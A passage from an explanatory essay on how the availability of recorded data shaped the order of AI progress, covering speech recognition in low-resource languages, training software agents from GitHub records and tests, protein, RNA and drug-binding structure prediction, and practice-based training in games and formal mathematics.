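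The average makes the results look somewhat better than they are, because some languages started with very high error rates. Samoan fell from 472% to 39%, the largest relative gain in the study, but more than a third of the words are still wrong. Khmer fell from 158% to 19%, a much more useful result. Punjabi and Malayalam improved by only about a fifth and stayed near 80%.

To match a long recording with its official transcript, Asonitis and colleagues needed a speech recogniser that already worked tolerably in that language. When the recogniser was poor, most of the audio found no match, so the languages that most needed data yielded the least. They fine-tuned the recogniser on the few matches it had found and ran it again, which tripled the usable hours for Burmese without any new recordings. Much of the missing Burmese training data therefore already existed, but extracting it required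 a slightly better model.

### Whose voices, and which languages

Hours of transcribed speech are a crude measure of supply because the number of speakers also matters. In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) held the total amount of speech fixed and varied the number of speakers. With five hours of American English, going from one speaker to 15 cut character error on non-native accents from 19.8% to 15.6%. When they trained models on up to 40 hours from a single American speaker, the models kept improving on American accents, but their error on non-native accents stayed at around 20%. Once the number of speakers was fixed, replacing some of them with people who had other native accents made little difference, so the number of speakers seems to matter more than the range of accents.

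Data from one language can help make up for a shortage in another during the first stage of training, as Zolkepli's comparison with untrained models shows, but the benefit mostly disappears in later stages. Zolkepli trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-ASR 0.6B, on each of his 50 languages separately and on all of them together. Separate training gave a character error rate 2.8 points lower on average, and only eight languages did better with joint training. He then tested whether a model that had already learned 40 of the languages would learn the other ten faster. Some models started out ahead on the new languages, but the advantage was gone after as few as 25 clips of each. A larger model might have more room for 50 languages at once, so the first result may not hold for the largest systems.

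Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues (2026) found much the same with pairs of languages in *BuzzASR*. Adding a second language, even a related one, usually made results slightly worse. They fine-tuned separate copies of Whisper for 102 languages, with at most 100 hours each, and beat the original on 77 of them. The median language's character error fell by more than half. All the recordings were publicly available, in two collections. They conclude that the poor state of speech recognition in most widely spoken languages is "not just due to a lack of data", since at least 1,000 languages now have ten hours or more of transcribed speech.

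Their argument is strongest for languages that need only a usable first system. A pretrained model can do fairly well with ten hours of transcribed speech, but the Kinyarwanda results show that the next hundred hours still help considerably. Accuracy also depends on how developers use the data they have. When Keren and colleagues trained a smaller model on their collection as it stood, the character error rate was 26.4% for the group of languages with the least data. When they showed the model every language and every source equally often, the rate fell to 21.1% without any new recordings.

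## Why did programming advance before most other professional work?

Programmers document their work for their own use, so AI developers found records of programming ready-made, whereas Meta had to recruit and pay speakers to get transcribed recordings in hundreds of languages. Most teams store a project in a repository, which holds the source code and its history. A tool such as Git saves each set of changes as a commit, with the author, the date and a short explanation, so the team can find the change that broke something and undo it. Users report bugs and request features in written issues. A programmer who has a fix opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the new code into the main version, and colleagues comment on it and often ask for revisions before accepting it. Many projects also contain automatic tests, which check that later changes don't break what already works.

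GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, had 630 million of them in October 2025 (Heise, *GitHub*, 2025). Many are private, but *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) counted 21.5 million public repositories in Python and 18.7 million in Java in July 2025. GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026), describes 2026 as a record year. Developers merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to 30 September 2026, or about 108 million a month, compared with 43 million a month a year earlier (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026).

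AI now produces much of this material. More than 40% of September's pull requests began as drafts by AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, up from 17% in March. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that monthly commits rose sixfold in a year, to 7.4 billion. This recent growth is largely a result of AI's skill at programming, so it can't explain where the skill came from. The older records, which people wrote, matter for that explanation.

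Software records include process data as well as finished work. A finished program shows what working code looks like, and a repository's history also shows how someone fixed faulty code, what complaint prompted the change, and what a reviewer disliked about the first version. The model in Forethought's example, trained only on finished spreadsheets, has no such process data. Software records still have gaps, because programmers usually commit code when they have something worth saving, so an hour of wrong guesses may leave no trace. They also rarely write down how they found a bug.

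### From a bug report to a training task

Suppose a user of a calendar program reports that the last day of each month never appears. A programmer finds a loop that stops one day early and fixes it by changing "<" to "<=". She adds a test that checks whether 31 January appears and links her pull request to the user's report. Years later, a researcher can use Git to restore the code from before the fix, then use that code and the report as an exercise, with the programmer's change as an example solution.

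Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *SWE-RL*. They gathered the public record of GitHub activity from January 2015 to August 2024, copied 4.6 million repositories, and assembled 24 million merged pull requests with their discussions and the code before and after each change. In early experiments they showed the model only the files the programmer had changed, and it learned to edit every file it saw, so they added related files that needed no change. About 11 million pull requests remained after they removed those that were made by bots, empty or extremely large. For training they selected pull requests that changed program code and were linked to a bug report.

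The model read the report and the old code, reasoned about the problem and wrote a patch, meaning a set of edits. It scored −1 if the patch was in the wrong format. Otherwise its reward was the similarity between its patch and the programmer's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reward = 2M/T

M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two patches. The reward takes little compute because nobody has to run the software, but it measures correctness only crudely. If the programmer's patch has 200 characters and the model reproduces all of them except the "=", the reward is 2 × 199/399, or 0.997, even though the code still omits the last day of the month. A correct fix written in a different style would score lower.

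Even so, after Wei and colleagues applied the method to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, it solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues that people had checked. This suggests that a model can learn a good deal of software engineering from recorded examples without tests in its training. Tests did contribute to the score, though, because the system wrote 500 patches for each issue and ran tests to help choose one. The model also improved at mathematics and general language questions, which were not part of this training. A version that the researchers fine-tuned on worked examples built from the same pull requests, mixed with other material, got worse on such tasks on average.

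Later projects used tests to set the reward. In the calendar example, the test for 31 January fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so any patch that makes it pass counts as a solution, however it is written. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) started from 21,336 such tasks, drawn from about 3,400 Python repositories. Each task had an issue, a snapshot of the repository, the human solution, a set of tests and an environment in which the old software could run. They dropped tasks with unclear descriptions, tasks whose tests required the model to guess a particular name, and tasks that changed more than seven files. They also ran the tests 50 times and dropped tasks with inconsistent results. This left 7,249 tasks.

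The model worked on the tasks as an agent. It could search the files, run commands, read the error messages and try again before it submitted a patch. If the tests passed, it received a reward of 1, minus a penalty for taking too many steps. If they failed, it received nothing for the patch. Golubev and colleagues began with an open model, Qwen2.5-72B, that solved about 11% of SWE-bench Verified. They first fine-tuned it on 6,548 of its own successful attempts, which raised the score to 20%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. The final model also solved 35% of newer tasks from May and 32% from June, none of which were in the training set. These scores come from single attempts, so they aren't comparable with the 41.0% that Wei and colleagues reached by choosing among hundreds of attempts.

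The two projects also show that requiring working tests excludes much of the available material. Golubev and colleagues had a few thousand tasks, while Wei and colleagues could draw on millions of pull requests. The tests were themselves by-product data, since programmers had written them to protect their own projects. Programming's advantages of automatic checking and abundant records therefore partly overlap, because much of the checking relies on tests that came with the records.

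### The same problems in different languages

Programming had abundant training data, automatic tests and unusually strong demand. AI developers are programmers, so they can quickly spot a bad answer and save time with a good one. Companies also pay for coding tools, and Heise reports that almost 80% of GitHub's new users tried its AI assistant within their first week. Any of these advantages might explain why programming advanced early. Comparing programming languages helps separate the effect of data from the effect of testing, because a computer can run tests in all of them, while the amount of existing code varies enormously.

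Giagnorio and colleagues translated the same problems into nine languages, including two new ones, Gleam and MoonBit. For those two, ChatGPT wrote drafts and two of the researchers made major corrections, because ChatGPT could barely write either language. Gleam's creator checked a sample of 50 and suggested mostly stylistic changes. The table shows how often four models passed the tests on the first attempt in the hardest set, which has 227 problems.

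| Languages | Public repositories per language, July 2025 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 18.7 to 21.5 million | 59–89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 22,200 to 981,000 | 27–84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 2,900 and 400 | 0–1% |

The ranges for the established languages overlap because they cover four models of different strength. Models can still do well in a language with a small fraction of Python's code, but their performance collapses somewhere between Racket's 22,200 repositories and Gleam's 2,900. The gap in training data was even wider than these counts suggest, since only 560 Gleam and seven MoonBit repositories existed by March 2024, the latest known cutoff for the models' training data. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and two versions of Qwen, which are old by the standards of late 2026, so current systems may well do better.

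Demand could produce the same pattern, since a popular language has more paying users as well as more code, which gives AI developers more reason to train for it. A second part of the study avoids this problem by changing only the data. Giagnorio and colleagues collected code from 2,159 Gleam and 262 MoonBit repositories, removed files that overlapped with the test problems, and continued pretraining two open Qwen models on the rest. The share of hard problems solved rose to about 15%, a larger improvement than the models got from worked examples or relevant documentation in the prompt.

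The researchers then tried to combine the new knowledge with the ability to follow instructions. Developers usually release a base model, which has only gone through pretraining, and an instruction-following version of it. Both have the same structure, so one can subtract their adjustable numbers from each other. The researchers added this difference to the base model that they had trained on the new language:

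new model = M_trained + (M_instruct − M_base)

The resulting model solved more than 25% of the hard problems. The addition contained no further Gleam or MoonBit code, so the earlier failure came partly from the model's trouble using what it already knew. A few thousand repositories could hardly have taught a model to program from nothing. Presumably it already knew from other languages how to sort a list or search a table, and mainly had to learn a new notation.

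Companies also want coding assistants for their in-house languages, which commercial assistants don't support. Giagnorio and colleagues give this as the practical reason for their study. The market for any one in-house language is small, but these cases show that demand doesn't produce the capability when training examples are missing.

### When similarity matters more than popularity

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports an even larger gap. It tested models in five "esoteric" programming languages, which people invented as jokes or puzzles. A program in Shakespeare looks like the script of a play, and one in Whitespace consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks. On 80 problems that the best models solved completely in Python and JavaScript, the highest score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, or nine problems. No model solved any problem in Whitespace. The models included GPT-5.4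 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were leading systems in early 2026 but are older than those in the latest measurements of software agents.

All the models were given the languages' full documentation. Adding three solved examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4 reached 11.2% in a setup that let it run its program, read the errors and revise it up to five times, so automatic feedback did little to help a model that could barely program in the language. Sharma and Chopra did not try training models with such feedback over thousands of problems, so their results don't show whether that would work.

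The esoteric languages are scarce, but they are also designed to be hard, and Sharma and Chopra consider the design the more important obstacle. Their repository counts support this view. They counted repositories by the topic labels that owners attach, which misses most projects but allows a comparison. Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, had 2,028 repositories and Befunge-98 had 86, yet the best score was 6.2% in Brainfuck and 11.2% in Befunge-98. If data were decisive, Brainfuck should have scored higher. Befunge-98 has built-in commands for ordinary arithmetic, while a Brainfuck program must do even multiplication by repeatedly adding or subtracting one. EsoLang-Bench is therefore weaker evidence about data than the experiment with Gleam and MoonBit, which are general-purpose languages meant for practical work.

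A result from September 2025 seems to contradict the link with data altogether. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models*, gave 14 models the same 267 tasks in six languages and found that popularity did not predict performance. GPT-4o mini's scores, for programs that passed the tests at the first attempt, were:

| Language | Popularity, as the study ranked it | Tasks solved |
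|---|---|---|
| Python | high | 58.9% |
| PHP | low | 57.6% |
| JavaScript | medium | 52.4% |
| C++ | medium | 23.1% |
| C# | low | 21.7% |
| Java | high | 17.0% |

Java came last despite being among the most popular languages, and PHP scored almost as high as Python. Scores were higher in Python, PHP and JavaScript, which don't require a programmer to declare what type of value a variable holds, such as a whole number or a piece of text. C++, C# and Java do require this. A larger Qwen2.5 model showed the same split, scoring 23% to 34% in the three languages without required declarations and 11% or less in the other three.

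If skill transfers between similar languages, PHP benefits from the Python and JavaScript code in the training data as well as its own, so the number of PHP repositories understates the amount of relevant data. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment that fits this explanation, in which a few solved examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. That gain was far bigger than in the esoteric languages in their own study. But Wang and colleagues translated their tasks from Python, so another explanation is that the tasks may simply suit languages that work like Python.

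All six languages are also popular. Their shares of GitHub activity differ only by a factor of five in one ranking that the study used, whereas the languages in Giagnorio and colleagues' comparison differ by a factor of more than 50,000 in their number of repositories. Kinyarwanda speech recognition improved quickly over the first 50 hours of recordings and slowly after a few hundred, and programming languages may behave similarly. The amount of code would then matter a lot for Gleam and much less for PHP. Wang and colleagues suggest that the variety and quality of the data matter more than how widely people use a language. Their result is evidence that popularity is a poor proxy for useful data, but it doesn't show that data is unimportant.

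### How far software agents have come

The best-known measure of progress in programming comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. In its usual form, the estimate assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

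chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success declines. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work for five hours, or that it reliably does whatever a person does in that time.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks,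 models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. Cotra's 12-hour figure had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had to guess how long people would need for some of them. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 software tasks and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

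Time horizons measured on benchmark tasks also overstate the length of tasks that models can complete in messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated METR's horizons from a general index of capabilities, which may explain some of the gap, but the extrapolation error would have to be very large to explain all of it.

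METR's newer tasks make it possible to compare work that can be checked automatically with work that can't, within AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. AI companies want help designing experiments as well as writing code, so a lack of demand probably doesn't explain the difference. The lack of an automatic check is a more likely reason, although good records of how researchers design evaluations are also much rarer than records of how programmers fix bugs. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving at such hard-to-score tasks.

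Ordinary office work shows a similar lag. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Far more people do office work than write software, so market size alone can't explain why programming came first.

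## Why were protein structures predicted before RNA structures and drug binding?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids, called the protein's sequence, is cheap. Finding the shape takes an experiment such as X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow crystals of the protein and locate its atoms from how the crystals scatter X-rays. This can take months or years for a single protein. Biologists tried for about 50 years to compute the shape from the sequence, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so for most of the proteins in a blind test.

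Programmers can test new code in seconds, but a computer can check a predicted protein structure only if somebody has already determined the real one. Quick automatic checks therefore can't explain the early success with proteins. Predicting RNA structures and predicting how drugs bind to proteins involve many of the same methods and researchers as predicting protein structures, but the results are still much less reliable.

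### A public archive and a blind test

Since 1971 researchers have stored the structures they determine in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), which Berman and Burley (2025), in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, call the first open-access digital archive in biology. It began with seven structures, according to Cancer Research UK's *Data science* (2026). Ewan Birney, a director of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, recalls in *AlphaFold* that crystallographers came to insist that researchers deposit their structures. Journals and funders later required it too. RCSB PDB, the archive's American branch, reported that it had more than 250,000 entries by the end of February 2026. Most of these data are a by-product of other research, since biologists usually determined a structure to answer a question about that particular protein.

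The field also had a trusted test, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Every two years since 1994, its organisers have given research groups the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have solved, or are about to solve, but have not released. Nobody can look up the answers or train on them. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* gives the typical deadline for predictions as three weeks. Birney credits AI talent, open data and this contest for AlphaFold, so protein structure prediction, like ImageNet, combined a dataset with a way to measure progress.

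More structures did not bring steady progress in prediction. RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* shows that the number of protein-only entries more than doubled between 2000 and 2004, from 11,560 to 24,802. Yet prediction hardly improved between about 2000 and 2010, according to *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, a 2026 essay by couteiral, a protein-modelling researcher who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper. Researchers could copy the known structure of a related protein if at least about a quarter of its amino acids matched. Otherwise, they had to search an enormous number of possible shapes for the one with the lowest energy, which rarely worked.

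### How related sequences reveal a shape

Researchers solved this problem with a second kind of data, the sequences of related proteins. Most proteins have relatives in other species, with different sequences but nearly the same shape. Suppose positions 20 and 85 of a protein touch when it folds, and one carries a positive charge and the other a negative charge, so they attract. If a mutation makes both positive, they repel and the protein may fall apart. So when one of these positions has changed in a surviving relative, the other has usually changed too.

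This leaves a statistical trace. Line up the relatives so that matching positions form columns, and compute

C = f(a, b) − f(a) · f(b)

where f(a) is the share of relatives with amino acid a in the first column, f(b) is the share with b in the second, and f(a, b) is the share with both. If half the relatives are positive at position 20 and half are negative at position 85, chance alone would produce the combination in a quarter of them, and C would be zero. If the two positions always carry opposite charges, the combination occurs in half of them, and C is 0.25.

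Two positions can also vary together because both touch a third. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, then A and C will have a correlation of about 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) even though they don't touch. Statistical methods from around 2010 estimated all the pairs jointly to remove such indirect effects. They needed many sequences, because a protein with 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs of positions, and many pairs will seem related by chance in a small sample. Researchers had proposed the idea in 1994, but it became useful only as sequence databases grew. According to couteiral, some researchers attribute most of the decade's progress in predicting contacts to that growth.

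### What AlphaFold 2 did with both

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on PDB structures released up to April 2018, when the archive held about 140,000. The system searched several databases for sequences related to a given protein. One of these databases had 2.2 billion sequences, more than 15,000 for every known structure. Many came from genetic material in environmental samples such as soil and seawater.

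The network keeps two tables, one of the aligned relatives and one of every pair of positions in the protein, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. It also compares pairs in triangles, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. A second part of the network turns the result into coordinates for the atoms, which the system feeds back in several times to refine them. Jumper and colleagues credit this built-in geometry with letting the network learn much more from the limited number of structures. In the quantization model's terms, a better design reduced the number of examples the network needed.

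The researchers also made extra training data. A first version of the network predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences whose structures nobody had determined. The researchers kept the highest-confidence predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from these predictions and one quarter from the PDB. This improved accuracy considerably, although training on the PDB alone already gave good results.

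For the CASP14 contest, in 2020, Jumper and colleagues reported error as the typical distance between predicted and true positions:

r.m.s.d. = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²)/N)

Here each d is the distance between an amino acid's central carbon atom in the predicted structure and the same atom in the experimental one, after a computer has aligned the two structures as closely as possible. The calculation leaves out the worst 5% of positions. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best group's was 2.8. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the contest, found in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that AlphaFold 2's models were often essentially indistinguishable from experimental structures.

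Better data can't explain that lead, because the other groups had access to the same archive and several used the same database of 2.2 billion sequences. Computing power probably doesn't explain it either, since couteiral estimates that the training run would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices, though this excludes the failed experiments before it. For proteins, then, the method came last, at least a couple of years after the data became available.

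The data was still necessary. When Jumper and colleagues removed either of two databases rich in environmental samples, accuracy on the CASP14 proteins fell by less than one point on GDT, a 100-point scale that measures how much of a structure is in the right place. When they removed both, it fell by 6.1 points. Accuracy barely changed for most proteins, but it changed by more than 20 points for a few. It dropped substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 relatives in the databases and improved little beyond about 100. The first relatives therefore matter most, much like the first hours of transcribed speech in Kinyarwanda.

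### RNA has fewer structures and looser shapes

RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block. Some RNA molecules carry instructions for making proteins, while others fold and do other jobs in the cell. *Machine Learning for RNA-Targeting Drug Design* (Karroucha, Oliver and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Protein Data Bank (PDB) held 232,962 protein structures in 2025 but only 8,767 RNA structures, a ratio of about 27 to one.

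At CASP16 in 2024, 65 groups competed to predict the structures of 42 targets made of RNA or DNA. Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues judged the results generally poor in *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* (2025). No prediction of a natural RNA with a previously unseen structure had a TM-score above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The best groups all relied on human experts, whereas AlphaFold 2 had beaten everyone at proteins four years earlier. Accuracy depended mostly on whether the PDB already contained a similar structure. After allowing for this, Kretsch and colleagues found no notable improvement over earlier blind tests, despite the arrival of deep learning and of AlphaFold 3, which also handles RNA.

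A shortage of known structures is the obvious explanation for why RNA came later, but it works only if the absolute number of structures matters, rather than the share of known molecules that have one. Reviews often cite the share, which is about as small for proteins as for RNA. *Machine Learning for RNA Secondary Structure Prediction* (Sacco, Bussi and Sanguinetti, 2026) puts it below 0.01% for RNAs that don't code for proteins. Jumper and colleagues had structures of around 100,000 distinct proteins, about 0.005% of 2.2 billion sequences.

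RNA's evolutionary record is also harder to use. Sacco and colleagues describe a "homology bottleneck". Finding positions that change together requires a large, accurate alignment of related RNAs, but aligning them correctly often requires knowing something about their structure. Some RNAs have no known relatives. At CASP16, groups did fairly well at predicting which building blocks pair to form helices, which suggests they could get some information from the alignments. They did worse at predicting the contacts that hold the helices in place. One group of predictions got the overall fold of a completely new RNA right, but not the finer details.

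RNA also differs physically from protein. *RNA Dynamics and Interactions Revealed through Atomistic Simulations* (Languin-Cattoën and Bussi, 2026) explains that many RNA molecules switch between several shapes of similar energy. It cites simulations in which RNA had many more competing ways to fold than typical proteins, so a prediction method is more likely to settle on a wrong one. Karroucha and colleagues note that the same flexibility makes RNA difficult to study by crystallography. Flexibility therefore makes RNA structures harder to predict and also keeps the archive of known structures small, so a simple comparison of structure counts will overstate the effect of data.

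Some proteins have a similar problem. Bissan Al-Lazikani, writing for Cancer Research UK, says AlphaFold 3 can't predict the structure of c-Myc, a protein important in many cancers, because experimental data is lacking. However, much of c-Myc has no stable shape on its own, so there may be no single structure for experimenters to deposit or a model to predict.

### Drugs have no relatives

Most drugs are small molecules that work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. A model that predicts how a drug binds has to find the pocket, place the drug in it and allow for any change in the protein's shape. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, does all three together, as do several open models based on its design.

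Models that predict drug binding have far fewer relevant examples than the size of the PDB suggests. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the archive holds more than 240,000 protein structures, of which about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug. A drug also has no evolutionary history, so there are no related sequences to show which parts touch. Similar drugs can also behave differently. In one series of compounds that couteiral describes, adding a methyl group (one carbon atom with its hydrogens) changed a drug's potency 250-fold.

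AlphaFold 3 places more than 75% of the molecules in a popular drug-binding benchmark within two ångströms of the right position, but results on new targets vary much more. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reports tests of an open model on proteins of interest to drug developers. The model's 25 best guesses included a correct answer in 92.2% of cases for an enzyme from enterovirus A71, but in 28.2% for another enzyme, FatA. For the enzymes that copy the genetic material of the dengue and Zika viruses, such models succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases. Colbert attributes these last failures to the enzymes' flexibility and to how little they resemble the training data. As with RNA, the effect of training data is therefore hard to separate from other causes. Further training on structures of the same target bound to small drug fragments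 helped in some cases but not others.

Another experiment, which couteiral recounts, suggests that the models partly memorise. Researchers took a protein that binds ATP, the cell's energy carrier, and changed every amino acid lining its pocket to glycine, the smallest one. This removed the parts that hold ATP in place, but all four models still put it in the pocket. They did so even when the researchers filled the pocket with bulky amino acids that left no room. This looks like a gap in the training data, since an archive of successful bindings has few examples of molecules that almost fit. Models might learn some of the physics, couteiral thinks, from many sets of near-identical molecules with structures and measurements for each molecule.

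Drug companies own much of the missing data. John Karanicolas of AbbVie told Nature that the companies' internal collections contain exactly what the Protein Data Bank (PDB) lacks. Nine companies now belong to a consortium that trains models on these collections without pooling them. In its first project, five of them used federated learning to further train OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3. Each company trained a copy of the model on its own computers and shared only the updated parameters, which the organisers combined into one model.

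Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* describes a model trained on 20,167 private structures from five companies. On 1,056 structures held back for testing, the share of drugs placed in the correct position rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, still less than half. The new model was also about 11 percentage points ahead of the best public model tested, and it beat every version trained on a single company's data. Apheris sells the technology behind the project, and the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of target because the test structures came from the same five companies. But because the companies improved an existing model by adding data, without a new design, the result is much better evidence for the effect of data than a comparison between proteins and RNA.

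Four companies have begun a second project, on how tightly drugs bind. The models belong to the participating members, so academic researchers will not benefit directly.

### Is the number of structures the real constraint?

An essay by couteiral argues that AlphaFold succeeded by using the evolutionary record, and that progress slowed once researchers moved on to problems where this record is weak or absent. Couteiral doesn't think a shortage of data is the problem, because the models have improved only modestly since AlphaFold 2, even though the PDB has grown from about 140,000 structures in 2018 to about 240,000 and investment has grown by orders of magnitude. According to couteiral, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has also said repeatedly that data is not the problem.

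The modest gains are weaker evidence than they seem. If prediction error follows a power law with an exponent of 0.3, as in the earlier illustration for language models, growing the archive 1.7-fold would cut the reducible error by only about 15%. Many of the new structures are also near-duplicates of old ones, and only about 3,000 that contain a drug have appeared since the cutoff for AlphaFold 3's training data. An archive that grows mainly by adding kinds of structures it already covers well should bring only small gains on drug binding.

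The evolutionary record is also data, most of which biologists gathered for other reasons. So couteiral's argument weakens explanations based on the number of known structures, but it supports the broader claim that the available data determines which problems are solved first. Evolutionary data doesn't fully explain AlphaFold's success, though, because its models also work well on many artificial proteins, which have no evolutionary history. The essay suggests that designers choose unusually simple, stable shapes, so the model needs little searching and can rely on what it learned from known structures about which shapes are plausible.

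The three problems differ in several ways at once:

| | Single proteins | RNA | Drugs bound to proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public structures | 232,962 | 8,767 | about 10,600 |
| Evolutionary record | usually rich | often thin or hard to align | none for the drug |
| Physical difficulty | mostly one stable shape | often several shapes | tiny chemical changes can matter |

Proteins have the advantage in every row, so the order of progress fits explanations based on structures, evolution or physics, and three cases are too few to separate them. A new method could also still narrow the gap. In 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, announced IsoDDE, a model that by the company's own account roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases. Mohammed AlQuraishi, whose laboratory helped to build OpenFold3, told Scientific American that the model's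 success with molecules very unlike its training data suggests "something pretty novel". Proprietary data may also have helped, but Isomorphic has published too little for outsiders to tell.

Strong commercial demand and heavy investment have not yet made drug binding as predictable as the shape of a single protein. By couteiral's account, AlphaFold 2 was a side project at DeepMind, while Isomorphic Labs has raised more than $2.5 billion, largely to work on the harder problem of drugs. Most of that money arrived after AlphaFold 2's success, so we can't tell from it what earlier funding would have achieved.

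## When can automatic checking replace recorded examples?

Each new example of a drug bound to a protein requires an experiment. Where a computer can check answers automatically, an AI system can make its own examples far more easily. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The improved model then tries again. In the simplest version, which Golubev and colleagues used first, developers fine-tune the model on its own correct answers. With reinforcement learning, the model also learns from its failures which approaches to avoid.

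### The first success has to come from somewhere

One round of practice yields

checked solutions = problems × attempts per problem × success rate

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 2% of its attempts. If it makes 100 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, it produces about 2,000 correct solutions that nobody had to write. If training on these raises its success rate to 10%, the next round yields about 10,000.

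How much the model learns also depends on how the correct solutions are spread across the problems. If the model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, about 867 of the 1,000 problems will have at least one correct solution. But if it always solves the same 20 problems and always fails the rest, all 2,000 correct solutions will be for problems it can already solve reliably.

If a model's success rate is zero, more attempts won't produce any solutions. A rate of one in a billion is hardly better, since 100,000 attempts would have about one chance in 10,000 of producing a solution. Reinforcement learning fails for the same reason. If every attempt gets a reward of zero, the rewards don't show which attempts came closer.

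Recorded data usually provides the first successes. Pretraining on human text and code raises the success rate from almost zero to a few per cent, and practice can then raise it further. The models in Sharma and Chopra's tests solved no problems in the programming language Whitespace, so practice on those problems would have given them nothing to learn from. Developers can sometimes get round this by starting with easier problems or giving credit for partial solutions.

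### From board games to proofs

AlphaZero needed no recorded games because it could get its first wins by playing against itself. Its early moves were nearly random, but even random games of chess sometimes end in checkmate, and the rules alone then determine the winner. Its opponent improved as it did, so the games never became too easy or too hard.

Mathematics has no opponent to play against, and a random string of symbols is almost never a proof. Most written mathematics is also hard for a computer to check, because mathematicians use ordinary language and leave out steps they consider obvious. Lean is a programming language in which people can write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Checking these proofs takes little computation, but few people had written proofs in Lean. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its system AlphaProof, it attributed AI's weakness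 at mathematics partly to limited training data.

AlphaProof got round the shortage of proofs by collecting problems instead. A language model produced 80 million problems by translating mathematical statements into Lean (Nature Asia, 2025). AlphaProof then learned to prove them by reinforcement learning (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Even a wrong translation could be a useful exercise, because Lean checks the proof against the translated statement rather than the original. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

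AlphaProof therefore used much less human work than a system that learns from finished proofs. But people had still posed most of the original problems, and the translator was a language model trained on human writing. A year later, Gemini Deep Think achieved a gold-medal result in ordinary language, which showed that olympiad problems don't require formal proofs.

### Mathematics in late 2026

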